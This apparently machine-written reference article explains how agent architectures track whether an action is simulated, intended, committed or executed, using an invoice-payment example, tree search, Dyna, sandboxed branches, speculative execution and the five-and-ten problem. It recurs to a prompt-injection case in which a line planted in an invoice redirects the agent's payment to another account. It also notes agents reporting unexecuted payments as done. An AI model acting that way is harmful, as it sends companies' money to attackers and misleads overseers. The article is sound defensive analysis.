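# Simulated, intended, committed and executed actions in agent architectures

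## What separates simulated, intended, committed and executed actions

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that pursues a goal by repeatedly choosing an action and observing the result. Its architecture is the arrangement of its parts, such as those that plan, check actions, hold bank credentials and keep the log. Every agent architecture has to track how far along an action is. An action is simulated when the agent has only worked out what the action would do, intended when the agent has decided to do it, committed when the agent has released it and can no longer take it back, and executed when it has changed something in the world. An agent that handles money or files becomes dangerous when part of the system treats an action as having a different status from its actual one.

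Philosophers have described in detail what it means to intend something, database engineers have done the same for committing a change, and payment law sets the point after which a payer can no longer withdraw an order. People who build AI agents borrow from all three fields, but they do not always mean the same thing by the same term.

### One payment, four statuses

*PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on deciding which of an agent's proposed actions to let through, describes a case in which a company asks its agent to pay an invoice to account B. The invoice also contains a line directing the money to account C.

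The agent first works out that paying the €4,000 invoice from an account holding €10,000 would leave €6,000 for Friday's wages. The payment is so far a *simulated action*, one whose consequences the agent works out, or tries in a copy of the environment, without affecting the world. Where the environment can be copied, Yan and colleagues test each candidate course of action in a restored copy and run only the chosen one live. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) divides an agent's state into its own context and beliefs, which software can always roll back by cutting the record off at an earlier point, and the state of the world, which can be rolled back only partly. Apart from using computing time, a simulation changes only the context, so it leaves nothing in the world to undo. The agent may conclude from it only that €6,000 will remain *if* the payment goes out. Evidence that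 the payment was simulated has to come from how the system is set up, for instance from credentials that open only a test account, and not just from a line in the agent's notes calling the run a test.

Next the agent settles on paying B on Thursday. The payment is now an *intended action*, which the agent plans around but can still drop. It keeps the €4,000 free and stops comparing ways to pay. It may assume that the payment will happen unless something changes, but not that anybody has approved it or that the supplier has the money. An intention requires no outward step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives the example of someone who intends to write a book review but has yet to open the book. It also distinguishes preparing, such as buying flour and eggs, from beginning, such as turning on the oven the following week. An action that has only been prepared for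 is still merely intended. If the agent fills in the payment form and saves it as a draft, it has a *staged effect*, which is prepared and recorded but not released, and the agent can still cancel the payment by deleting the draft. In software, the evidence for an intention is an entry in a plan or queue, together with behaviour that fits it.

A *committed action* is one that the agent has released for execution and can no longer unilaterally withdraw, though it may still fail or arrive late. Payment rules differ on when an order reaches that point, so an order that is committed in one jurisdiction may still be withdrawable in another. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2015/2366 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2015), which governs payment services, a payer generally cannot revoke an order once the payer's own bank has received it. If the payer has dated the order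 for a later day, the payer can revoke it until the end of the business day before. New York sets a later cutoff. Under the rule in the New York State Senate's *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order* (2025), a cancellation works if it reaches the bank in time for the bank to act on it before accepting the order. After acceptance, it works only if the bank agrees or the transfer system's rules allow it. Once the payee's bank has accepted, the order must also be unauthorised or involve one of a few kinds of mistake, such as a duplicate.

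At this point the order is out of the agent's control, so the agent should not send a second one, but it also should not assume that the money has moved. A European bank can still refuse an order that fails the conditions of the customer's contract. Otherwise, it has until the end of the next business day to credit the payee's bank. The bank's acknowledgement that it has received or accepted the order is the evidence for this status.

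The payment becomes an *executed action* when it takes effect in the world, which here means the money has reached B. The agent may then treat the balance and the debt as changed, and it can offset the payment only with a new action. Evidence of execution must come from the receiving side, so a sentence reading "invoice paid" is not enough. Similarly, under the European Union directive, the payer's bank stays liable for a missing payment unless it can prove that the payee's bank received the amount.

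An executed action can still be wrong. If the agent supplied the wrong account number, the directive treats a payment to that number as correctly executed, and the payer's bank only has to make reasonable efforts to recover the money. *Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of spoken assistants, makes a similar distinction for tools in general. Running a tool is not evidence that the intended state changed, and observing a changed state does not yet verify that the user's goal has been met. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) likewise separates issuing an action from verifying that the user's objective is complete.

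A payment is a convenient example because it passes through the four statuses over hours or days. Many actions pass through them much faster. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) ran updates through a database tool, and each update committed before the tool returned. The agent therefore had no time to change its mind, and a rollback command sent afterwards had no open transaction to reverse.

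### Two senses of commitment

In philosophy, commitment is a feature of a mind. Alonso (2024), in *A Hybrid View of Commitment*, describes Michael Bratman's influential account, in which someone who intends to do something has settled whether to do it, resists reconsidering without new reasons, looks for means, and will normally at least try when the time comes. A desire doesn't settle the question, so someone can want to see a film tonight but stay in with a novel without there being anything wrong with the desire. Alonso thinks that commitment in the everyday sense is firmer than bare intention. If a person is doodling in a café for no purpose, almost any reason is enough to stop, but if they are doodling to avoid an obnoxious neighbour, they will keep at it even when their spouse wants to leave, though they can stop in either case.

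Agent theory adopted this sense. In *Intention is choice with commitment*, Cohen and Levesque define an agent's commitment to a goal by the conditions under which it may drop the goal. Belief-desire-intention architectures, which store those three attitudes as data, brought the idea into software.

"Commit" has a separate meaning in databases, unrelated to an agent's persistence in its intentions. Gray's *The Transaction Concept* (1981) took the transaction, a group of changes that takes effect whole or not at all, from contract law, in which parties negotiate and then bind themselves with a signature or handshake. Once a transaction commits, nobody can annul it, and only further transactions can alter its effects. For example, an employer who has underpaid someone makes a second payment for the difference. Such an action, which offsets one that can no longer be rolled back, is called *compensation*.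 *Cordon* (2026), a system that applies transactions to AI agents, uses "commit" in the same way. A side effect commits when it becomes durable or visible from outside and can no longer be rolled back automatically. An effect on an outside service commits when it is dispatched.

An agent that has decided to make a payment is committed to an intention, which it can still abandon. Once the bank accepts the payment order, the agent has committed an effect, and changing its intention does not change the order. Either kind of commitment can occur without the other. A stray request can release a payment that was not part of any plan, and an agent can intend to pay for weeks without releasing a payment.

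"Committed" also has a social sense. *Empty Commitments* (2026) traces how agent theory moved from persistence in one's own intentions to obligations between agents, and examines replies that promise what the agent has no means to deliver. For example, an agent that will not be running on Friday might say "I'll pay it on Friday" without having a working intention to pay or having released a payment order.

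The *commitment boundary* is the point an action must pass to go from intended to committed, together with the checks that apply there. Yan and colleagues place it after the model has proposed an action and before the executor, the component that runs actions, receives it. Xu and colleagues place it earlier, where a provisional interpretation of speech enters memory or shapes a plan, because the speaker may still be correcting the request while the system prepares to act on it. The later placement suits payments better, since abandoning a plan to pay someone has almost no consequences.

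### Effects that an agent can and cannot undo

What lies beyond the boundary largely determines how strict the checks there need to be. An *external effect* is a change outside the agent's own recoverable workspace, such as a sent message or a money transfer. Gray already distinguished "real" actions, such as dispensing cash, which nobody can undo, from ordinary database changes, which the system can and must undo after a failure.

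Zhai and colleagues sort the actions of AI agents into four classes. "Idempotent" actions, like reading a file, leave the world unmodified. A reversible action *a* has an exact inverse *a*⁻¹ that restores the previous state, as when an agent creates a file and then deletes it. A compensable action has no inverse, but a further action can make the result acceptable, as when an agent cancels a booked ticket for a fee. An irreversible action has no compensation, or its compensation has a prohibitive cost. The name "idempotent" is unfortunate, because the paper also defines it with a formula on which doing the action twice equals doing it once. Setting a flag satisfies that formula but changes the world, and the paper itself lists it as reversible, so the verbal definition is the better one to use.

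An action's class determines what happens when a user changes the instructions halfway and the action clashes with the new ones. If the action changed nothing, there is nothing to undo, and if it was reversible, the agent can undo it by performing the inverse action. If it was compensable, some loss is now unavoidable, however well the agent plans. If it was irreversible, the agent cannot satisfy the new instructions in full. These results follow directly from the definitions, so the paper's proof adds little, but they matter in practice because a more capable model still cannot reverse a settled payment. Better tools can help, and so can moving the irreversible step to the end of the job.

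Their summary measure, the reversibility ratio, is less convincing. It is the share of a task's available tools that are harmless or reversible, so it doesn't reflect how often the agent uses each tool or how much is at stake. An agent with nineteen read-only tools and one payment tool scores 0.95, even though it can empty the account with the payment tool.

Waghmare and Sufi add a class for recovery that needs another person, an outside process or unbounded effort, and they define restoration more strictly. The system must hold a full record of the earlier state, and the agent must already have the authority to restore it without anyone's help. Restoration also doesn't count if an outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state, which is why deleting a public message does not undo it.

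Their experiments show that having an undo command doesn't prove an action can be safely undone. They had an agent's tool edit a file, let a second writer change a different paragraph, and then restored the saved copy. This erased the second writer's work in all four test files. A merge that accounted for the later changes removed only the agent's edit, but it left the conflict unresolved when both edits were on the same line. In a database, deleting a table the agent had created also destroyed a row someone else had added since, and the database then looked exactly as it had at the start. Classifying tools by reversibility is also uncertain. Their draft registry labels 115 of 536 tools irreversible, but when one of the two authors reviewed a sample with AI assistance, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the registry, and 67 were more severe.

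Zhai and colleagues call a settled transaction irreversible, and so does *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate graphical interfaces. Gray's underpaid worker, however, is a case of compensation. Both views seem right, because whether a payment can be corrected depends on who has the money. If the agent pays B too little, a second transfer fixes it. If it pays B too much, it needs B to refund the excess. If a line planted in the invoice made the agent pay C, whoever planted it is unlikely to return the money.

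### What a language-model agent is

A language model is a program that generates text. A *language-model agent* is a program in which such a model repeatedly chooses actions, usually tool calls, and reads the results. A *tool call* is a structured request that the surrounding software runs, such as the name of a payment function with an amount and an account number.

In Yan and colleagues' notation, the agent at step *t* holds a history *h*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ) of observations and actions. The model uses that history to propose the next action *a*ₜ. If the action is a tool call, the executor runs it, and the result comes back as the observation *o*ₜ₊₁. In the invoice case, *o*₁ is the company's request, *a*₁ is a call to fetch the invoice, *o*₂ is the text of the invoice, and *a*₂ is the proposed transfer. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same loop for developers. The application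 sends the model a request with a list of tools, receives a tool call, runs the code on its own side, sends back the output and gets a reply. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says that the model "never runs anything on its own".

The actions in this loop include the model's reasoning, tool calls and final answers, all of which are generated text. The same model generates "Paying B would leave €6,000", "I will pay B", the call containing B's account number, and "I have paid B", and the text alone doesn't make the first a simulation or the last a fact. The model can generate "I have paid B" without ever having generated the call. Even the same call, character for character, moves money only if the software has connected it to a bank rather than a test copy.

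The surrounding software therefore has to assign the statuses. In *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, Nowaczyk (2025) has the model propose actions and the architecture validate, enact, bound and record them. The paper's running example is an agent that looks after the batteries of a vehicle fleet. After an overheating alert, the model proposes running a simulation and, if the risk turns out to be high, limiting the vehicle's power. A gateway checks the parameters and runs the simulation in an isolated sandbox. A supervising component authorises the power limit, which is reversible, only if the predicted risk exceeds a set threshold. If any check fails, the vehicle receives no command and a human takes over.

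In *Cordon*'s formal account, an enforcement mechanism observes only a projection of the agent's history. If a permissible history and a forbidden one look identical in that projection, the mechanism cannot reliably decide whether to let the effect commit. For example, a gateway that receives only "transfer €4,000 to account C" cannot tell whether the company or the invoice specified account C.

### Four confusions

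Each row describes an error of the whole system. The fault may lie in the model's text, in the software around it, or in a person who reads the text without checking the software.

| Confusion | Harm in the invoice case |
|---|---|
| The system executes a simulated action | A trial transfer reaches the live bank, and €4,000 leaves the account before anyone has decided to pay. |
| The system treats an intention as approved and final | The order goes out without anyone's approval, or after the supplier has withdrawn the invoice. |
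| The agent reports a committed action as executed | The bank refuses the order, the company's books show the debt as settled, and the supplier is still waiting. |
| The agent treats a real action as simulated | The agent tries out transfers freely on what it takes for a test copy, and every one of them moves money. |

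## Simulating an action without performing it

To plan by simulation, an agent copies the current state, applies a candidate action to the copy using a model of how the world responds, scores the resulting state, and discards the copy. It repeats this for every candidate and then releases one action, which is the only step that affects the world. In the invoice case, the agent copies the balance of €10,000, subtracts €4,000 for "pay today", and notes that the remaining €6,000 would cover the wages. It then discards the copy and starts again from €10,000 for "pay next week", which might carry a late fee. If it failed to restore the balance, it would wrongly evaluate "pay next week" from €6,000.

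### Three ways to plan by simulation

Tree search applies the loop to its own results. From every predicted state the program tries further actions, and it passes the value of the best continuation back up to the start. With a model *f* that gives the next state and a reward *r* for each action, a search *d* steps deep computes

*V*<sub>d</sub>(*s*) = max<sub>a</sub> [ *r*(*s*, *a*) + *V*<sub>d−1</sub>(*f*(*s*, *a*)) ],

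where *V*₀ is a rough estimate of how good a state is. In chess the program takes the minimum instead of the maximum on the opponent's turns. With thirty legal moves per turn, there are 810,000 sequences of four moves, so practical programs skip or sample most of them. However many positions the program examines, it moves one piece.

Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture, which dates from around 1990, uses simulation to learn as well as to choose. The agent takes a real action *a* in state *s*, receives a reward *r* and lands in a new state *s*′. It uses this experience to correct *Q*(*s*, *a*), its estimate of how good the action is:

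*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [ *r* + γ max<sub>a′</sub> *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*) ].

Here α sets the size of the correction and γ discounts later rewards. The agent also records in its model that *a* in *s* led to *r* and *s*′. Before the next real action, it picks some state-action pairs it has tried before, looks up their outcomes in the model, and applies the same formula to them. In a maze from Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, an agent without simulated steps needed about 25 trips to learn a near-optimal route, while an agent that took fifty simulated steps for each real one needed three.

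Real and simulated experience both change *Q* in Dyna, but only real experience changes the model. If simulated experience changed it too, the agent would be treating its own predictions as evidence that they were correct. An outdated model can still mislead the agent. In another of the textbook's mazes, a shortcut opens after the agent has learned the long way round, and the basic Dyna agent never finds it because every simulated trip confirms the old route. A variant of Dyna adds a bonus to the simulated reward for actions the agent has not tried for a long time, which leads it to try them again in the real maze.

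Receding-horizon control, also known as model predictive control, is common in chemical plants and vehicles. The controller measures the current state *x*₀ and computes the sequence of inputs *u*₀, …, *u*<sub>N−1</sub> that minimises the total predicted cost Σ ℓ(*x*<sub>k</sub>, *u*<sub>k</sub>), where *x*<sub>k+1</sub> = *f*(*x*<sub>k</sub>, *u*<sub>k</sub>) and the inputs stay within limits such as how far a valve can open. It applies *u*₀, discards the rest, then measures and solves the problem again. A payment agent built this way would plan the whole week on Monday, release only Monday's payments, and start on Tuesday from the balance the bank reports. On Monday it would simulate the payments for Tuesday to Friday but not intend them, because it does not keep them as a plan. Frequent measurement keeps errors in *f* from accumulating, but replanning on Tuesday can't reverse a wrong payment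 made on Monday.

### Simulating in the model's own text

These methods all need a model *f*. A chess program uses the rules of chess as *f*. A language-model agent can write out its predictions as text, query a separately trained world model, or run the action in a copy of the real environment.

Simulating actions in text takes the fewest resources. The agent prompts its language model to predict what it would see after each candidate action, then prompts the same model to score the predicted outcomes. WebDreamer, a web agent that works this way, raised the success rate of its underlying model from 26% to 37% on one benchmark. But removing the simulation for comparison also removes text about each candidate, so the gain might have come from the extra text rather than from any ability to predict outcomes.

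Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, separated the two. They used ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, and collected 1,590 decisions with four candidate actions each. One of the four was always impossible at that moment, such as taking an object from a shelf the agent had already left. A conventional planning program identified the best candidate. Three open models then rated each candidate from 1 to 9, and the experimenters changed only the accompanying note. The table gives the percentage of decisions in which the top-rated candidate was the best.

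| Note beside each candidate | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| What the action is meant to achieve | 69.6 | 86.4 | 87.0 |
| The model's own simulation | 66.5 | 85.2 | 85.3 |
| What the environment would really show | 78.7 | 93.8 | 93.3 |
| The real result with success and failure swapped | 57.9 | 77.8 | 75.5 |

The models use the notes, since true ones help and false ones hurt. But their own simulations make no measurable difference, partly because those simulations are inaccurate. Llama described 86% of the impossible actions as if they had worked, and the two larger models did so for about a quarter. All three were bad at predicting which objects would come into view, scoring 0.16 to 0.18 on a scale where 1 means a perfect match.

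The larger models' simulations were more accurate, but mostly in decisions where the model didn't need them. They identified the impossible action in over 80% of the decisions where the model had already ranked it last without simulation, but in only 62% of the others. Simulations helped when they supplied knowledge the model lacked. Llama gained 5 points when given Qwen's simulations, while Gemma, whose knowledge matched Qwen's, gained nothing.

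The results were different over 134 whole games, where self-simulation raised Qwen's success rate from 81.3% to 90.3%, about as high as with the true observations (88.8%). Yet when Qwen followed a simulation that placed the object it wanted somewhere new, the object was there only 32% of the time. A note that only repeated what the agent had last seen at each place produced two thirds of the gain. Chen and Chen conclude that self-simulation mainly restates what the agent already knows at the moment it has to choose, which saves it from searching a long history. That explanation fits the Qwen results well. Self-simulation also raised Gemma's success rate, from 70.9% to 76.9%, but this is weaker evidence than it first appears, because Gemma scored 77.6% when it took its first choice without rating candidates. The experiments also cover only one predictable environment and test simulations of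 only one step ahead.

Writing "paying B would leave €6,000" is a useful reminder for the invoice agent if the balance appears far back in its context. But the agent learns nothing about the bank by writing "the bank will accept the order".

### Simulating in a learned world model

A learned world model is a separate program trained on records of what real actions led to. Dyna's table of past outcomes is a very simple one. *AOSpec* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains a small language model on recorded command-line sessions to predict a command's output while it is still running, so that the agent can start its next step early. Some outputs, such as a comparison of two files the agent has already read, are predictable from the context. Others, such as the accuracy figures from training a neural network, don't exist until the command has run, so a better predictor would not help.

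AOSpec keeps the agent's early work only if the predicted output is byte-for-byte identical to the real one. Planning can tolerate less exact predictions, as long as they are right about the variables that affect the decision. A 2026 study that Chen and Chen cite found that error on those variables predicts how well an agent plans with a world model much better than total error does. For example, a model of a banking website could get every button label wrong and still be useful if it got the balance right.

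### Running trial actions in a copy of the environment

Running an action in a copy of the environment can give results that no prediction could. Wang and Zheng (2026) built BranchFS, described in *Fork, Explore, Commit*, a file system that gives each of an agent's attempts its own branch, a separate view of the same files. BranchFS copies a file only when an attempt first changes it, so creating a branch takes less than 350 microseconds however many files there are. While branches exist, the original is read-only. The first branch to succeed, for instance by passing a software test, writes its changes back in one step, and the system invalidates the others because they started from files that are now out of date. Branches can have branches of their own, as tree search requires.

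Copies also let an agent start on an action before it has decided to take it. A large model can take many seconds to choose an action that a small model would have guessed at once. *Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) adapts a technique from computer processors, which execute instructions before knowing whether the program will need them. A fast model guesses the next action, and the system starts on it but keeps the result only if the slow model chooses the same action.

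Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, organise this into rounds with three stages:

1. **Propose.** A small draft model proposes up to *k* actions in a row. The system runs each one in a copy of the environment, so the next proposal can build on its result.
2. **Verify.** The target model, the large one whose decisions count, chooses its own action at each point along that path. It works on all of these points at the same time.
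3. **Commit.** The system compares the two sets of choices in order. It keeps the proposals up to the first mismatch, adds the target's own action at that point, and discards everything after it.

Suppose the draft model proposes opening the invoice and then looking up B's bank details. The target model would also open the invoice, but would then check whether the company has already paid it. The system keeps the opened invoice, drops the lookup and runs the check, so the agent advances two steps in roughly the time it would usually wait for one.

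In LEAP, the copy in which an accepted action ran becomes the environment, so the action does not run a second time. The action passes from simulated to executed when the software adopts the copy. The method of Yan and colleagues described earlier instead tests candidates in a restored copy and then runs the chosen one live. Adopting the copy works only if it contains everything the action was supposed to change. Adopting a copied ledger would not complete a payment, for example, because a transfer made in the copy does not send money to the recipient.

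LEAP guarantees that the target model itself generated every committed action in the context where the system commits it. This follows from the matching rule, and an audit of 938 runs found no exception. The guarantee covers single actions but not whole sequences, because when a server processes several requests together, tiny rounding differences can change a word in the target's reasoning and then a decision. On the planning benchmark TaskBench, the target model working alone repeated its decisions exactly, but only 83% of LEAP runs matched them. On twenty customer-support tasks for a telephone company, no LEAP runs matched. The success rate changed little. In 16 comparisons on tasks with tools, LEAP solved more tasks in eight, fewer in five and the same number in three, and the difference was never more than three tasks.

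Authorship is also a weaker property than approval. If the line planted in the invoice caused the target model to output a payment to C, LEAP would commit that payment and its guarantee would still hold.

With a draft model of 0.6 billion parameters, LEAP finished tasks 1.10 to 1.63 times as fast as the target model alone. Training the draft model on the target's past actions made this possible, raising its agreement with one of the two target models from between 2% and 25% to between 64% and 75%, depending on the benchmark. When tools are fast, the speedup is roughly

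*S* ≈ *c* / (β + *D*),

where *c* is the number of actions committed per round, β is the wait for the target model and *D* is the time spent drafting, both measured in ordinary target steps. On one benchmark a round committed 2.05 actions and the speedup was 1.50, so a round lasted about 1.4 ordinary steps. Slow tools eat up the benefit, because LEAP has to wait for them while proposing. When Xu and colleagues added five seconds to every tool call, the speedup fell from 1.58 to 1.20 on the telephone tasks and from 1.20 to 1.02 on another set.

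AOSpec adds a check for outdated copies. Each copy records the trial action and the version of the files it started from. The system reuses the result only if the agent chooses exactly that action while the real files are still at that version. If a colleague has edited a file in the meantime, the system discards the trial and runs the action again.

### Paralysis in dreaming sleep

Mammals simulate actions every night while a physical block keeps them from performing them. In REM sleep, the stage that brings vivid dreams, a circuit in the brainstem inhibits the neurons that drive the muscles, so someone who runs in a dream lies still. The review *Rapid eye movement sleep behaviour disorder* recounts how Jouvet and Delorme removed this block in cats in 1965 by damaging the pons, a part of the brainstem. The cats moved about during REM sleep as if acting out dreams. Later experiments traced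 the paralysis to particular groups of cells and, according to *Neurophysiological Aspects of REM Sleep Behavior Disorder (RBD)*, stimulating the same regions paralysed waking animals. The block is therefore separate from the dream, and researchers can switch it on or off independently. Carlos Schenck and colleagues described the human form, REM sleep behavior disorder, in 1986. People who have it punch, kick and occasionally choke whoever is beside them. *REM sleep behavior disorder* cites studies in which patients or their partners were injured in 48% to 77% of cases, with injuries ranging from bruises to fractures and head trauma. During an episode the sleeper's eyes are closed, and *Awake or Sleeping?* describes the sleeper as attending to the dream and unaware of the real bedroom. Healthy sleepers usually take their dreams for real too, but they stay safe because the paralysis works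 whether or not they know they are dreaming.

### Simulated actions that affect the world

LEAP's guarantee covers the actions the system commits, but the system also runs actions that a small model proposes and the target model later rejects. These rejected actions did no harm in the experiments because every tool worked on a local, simulated service. In other settings, safety depends on how completely the copy reproduces the real environment.

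BranchFS copies only files. Wang and Zheng point out that abandoning a branch does not undo network messages or operations on devices. Suppose the invoice agent tries out a payment script in a branch, and the copied configuration file contains the live bank's address and the real access key. The trial transfer sends €4,000 from the real account, and deleting the branch does not return it. Files are not fully isolated either, because a link in the branch that gives the full path to a file outside it leads to the original.

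To keep a trial run from having real effects, the operator has to replace the real credentials with test ones and cut the network connection or route it to a stand-in service. Stating in the prompt that the run is a test does not stop a tool call from executing, and models have also described live internet access as simulated. Trial runs should exclude tools that the operator cannot isolate, and AOSpec follows this rule.

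Ye and colleagues also allow trial actions that the system can repair afterwards, for example with a refund. That seems too permissive for payments, since a refund depends on the recipient. They count web searches as safe. A search leaves the agent's own files unchanged, but it reveals to an outside company what the agent is considering. If the fast model's prediction was wrong, that company has received a query that the slow model never issued.

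A discarded branch can also leave effects behind. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Atomix*, a system that controls when the effects of an agent's tools become final. They ran two to sixteen competing branches and counted the effects left by the losing ones. Under all seven methods they compared, losing branches left no changes in memory, files or database rows. But under four of the methods, every losing branch's email stayed in the mailbox, so a run with sixteen branches left fifteen stray emails. Atomix left none because it held each email back until a branch had won.

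The comparison somewhat favors Atomix, because some of the rival methods in this test were configured to clean up only database rows. One of them leaked nothing in a separate test where it had instructions for email. When the experimenters labeled email as reversible, Atomix leaked just like the others, so correct labels on the tools matter at least as much as the choice of system.

Cleaning up also requires tagging each effect with the branch that caused it. Ending a branch should stop every program it started, since a background process left running can keep acting after its files are gone. *BunshinRL* (2026), a system that runs predicted tool calls while a model is still reasoning, cleans up files in the right order. When a prediction fails, it stops the call, deletes the writes made in that branch, and then starts the real call from the last valid snapshot.

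### Predictions stored as observations

A perfectly isolated simulation can still do damage through the agent's memory. If the invoice agent stores "balance: €6,000" after simulating the payment, then next week it may turn down a bill it could have paid, or conclude that B has been paid. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) describes the general pattern, in which an agent assumes its memory is accurate and acts on it without checking.

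Language models can't be trusted to tell afterwards what they simulated from what really happened. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested six open models on pairs of words. The second word came sometimes from the user and sometimes from the model, and the model was later asked which. When the question came within the same trial, the models always recognised their own words. When it came after a whole block of pairs, without feedback on earlier answers, they correctly attributed 76% of the user's words but only 38% of their own, where guessing would have given 50%. They therefore tended to credit the user with their own words. This kind of error is dangerous for an agent that stores predictions, because it could mistake a prediction for something it observed. Telling the models after each answer whether they were right brought both figures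 to about 57%. These are fairly small models from 2024 and 2025 and the task is artificial, so the percentages may not carry over to current agents.

It is safer for the software to attach the label when it writes the memory. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends that each entry record its type of source, time, author and supporting evidence, with raw observations kept apart from inferences. *WorldLines* (2026) similarly separates observations from reports for household robots. If the robot sees itself put a laptop on the sofa, it stores an observation, but if Bob says the laptop is there, it stores a report. Predictions need their own label and the condition they depend on, such as "€6,000 *if* the payment to B goes out, simulated on Tuesday". When the bank later reports a balance, the software should add it as a new entry and leave the prediction marked as a prediction, even if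 the two figures agree.

Summaries also have to preserve the label. Long-running agents periodically replace their history with a summary, often written by another model call. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) compares ways to do this for coding agents. One agent in the comparison wrote "I confirmed earlier" about a claim that came from the summariser and that the agent had never checked. Agents more often marked inherited claims as still needing a check when their summaries separated what someone had said from what someone had verified.

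## Errors that arise when an agent reasons about its own actions

A planner that simulates actions with a world model treats each action as an input and never has to predict which one it will choose. An agent that knows its own program, or rereads its own past actions as text, can misuse that information even if every entry in its memory is labeled correctly. It does so when it uses a fact about what it does as evidence about what its actions lead to. Researchers have worked out two cases mathematically. In one, an agent takes the smaller of two sums of money because it has validly proved that taking the larger one would yield nothing. In the other, a model that imitates experts makes a guess and then treats the guess as something an expert knew.

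### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the difficulties facing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, give the following example. An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about money. The agent is a program *A* that outputs 5 or 10, and the rest of the world is a program *U* that pays out whatever *A* outputs. The agent has the text of both programs and works like this:

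1. Search for a long time for proofs of sentences of the form "if *A* outputs 5, *U* pays *x*, and if *A* outputs 10, *U* pays *y*", where *x* and *y* can be 0, 5 or 10.
2. On finding such a proof with *x* greater than *y*, output 5.
3. If the search ends without one, output 10.

If the search runs long enough, this agent always takes the five. It looks harmless because the obvious values are *x* = 5 and *y* = 10, which would leave the agent with its default of 10. Demski recalls that someone once seriously proposed a very similar agent, in the discussion under *Decision Theory* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018), an online version of the same material.

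The error comes from how formal logic treats the word "if". The sentence "if X, then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false, so it is true whenever X is false. When the agent takes the five, both "if it takes the ten, it gets nothing" and "if it takes the ten, it gets a million" are therefore true. Such a sentence is a *spurious counterfactual*. It seems to describe what an action would lead to, but it is true only because the agent does not take that action.

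Switching from logic to probability doesn't help much, because the probability of a payoff given an action is *p*(payoff and action) / *p*(action), which is 0/0 for an action the agent is certain not to take.

### Löb's theorem and the spurious proof

Write □*P* for "*P* has a proof" in some formal system, such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. One might expect a reliable system to prove "if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true" for every sentence *P*. Löb's theorem, from 1955, shows that the system can do this only for sentences it can prove outright:

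□(□*P* → *P*) → □*P*.

By Löb's theorem, a consistent system can't prove "if 0 = 1 has a proof, then 0 = 1", because it would then also prove 0 = 1. For most sentences, the theorem only limits what the system can prove, since finding a proof about prime numbers has no effect on the primes. But when an agent acts on proofs, finding one changes what the agent does, and that can make a sentence about the agent true.

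Let *P* be the sentence "if *A* outputs 5, *U* pays 5, and if *A* outputs 10, *U* pays 0". The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose *P* has a proof. The search is long, so the agent finds it.
2. According to *P*, 5 pays more than 10, so the agent outputs 5.
3. *U* then pays 5, which makes the first half of *P* true.
4. The agent does not output 10, which makes the second half true as well.
5. So if *P* has a proof, *P* is true. This reasoning only traces what two known programs do, so the formal system can reproduce it and prove □*P* → *P*.
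6. By Löb's theorem, the system proves *P*. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

These steps form a valid proof of a true sentence. Thinking for longer would not help the agent, because the sentence is true as long as the agent acts on it. Similarly, an agent choosing between paying an invoice on time and paying it late with a fee could in principle prove that paying on time would bankrupt the company. The proof would be valid because the agent always pays late.

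The same argument doesn't also prove that the agent takes the ten. Demski explains that this is because the program treats the two bills differently. It takes the five if it finds a certain proof, but takes the ten only if it finds none. To show that a proof favouring the ten would lead the agent to take it, the system would have to rule out a second proof favouring the five. That amounts to proving its own consistency, which it can't do. If the programmer swapped the two bills in the code, the agent would take the ten for an equally bad reason.

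### How a spurious proof can come first

An agent that accepts the first proof it finds in favour of either bill does better in the simple case. If it tries short proofs first, it soon finds that taking the 5 yields 5 and taking the 10 yields 10. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that this depends on *U* being easy to predict. If *U* is a complicated program that gives the same payoffs, a spurious proof can be shorter than a genuine one because it doesn't have to work through the complications.

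*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Vladimir Slepnev, 2012) shows that an agent can choose the worse action even if it checks that every proof it acts on is valid. UDT is updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have wanted to adopt in advance and treats its choice as determining what every copy of its program does. In the example, action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10. A separate program supplies the agent with proofs, and the agent checks each one before acting on it. This program searches for a proof that action 1 yields 5 and that no other action yields more, and by Löb's theorem it finds one. The proof passes the check, so the agent takes action 1 and gets 5 instead of 10.

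Slepnev adds that nobody has to plant such a proof. If the program runs a long calculation before paying the 10, the genuine proof becomes longer while the spurious one stays about the same length. A designer who tries to save time by having the agent start with the actions likely to have short proofs may end up with the spurious one. If the long calculation ended in a payment of 0 instead, the agent could pick the right action because of the spurious proof, and a test of its choices alone would not reveal the fault.

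Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, traces the weakness to comparing actions. An agent is safe if it looks only for a proof of "if I take this action, I get at least $7" for some action, and then takes that action. Taking the action makes the "if" part true, so the sentence can't hold vacuously. An agent that compares actions also needs sentences about the ones it will reject. This includes an agent that takes a fallback action unless it can prove that another is better. If the fallback is to take the $10, the agent could prove that the fallback brings only $1 and take the $5 instead. Its claim about the fallback would then be vacuously true, because it never took the fallback. Fallbacks are common in practical systems, so this case seems more relevant to engineers than that of an agent that proves its choice is the best of all.

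### The chicken rule

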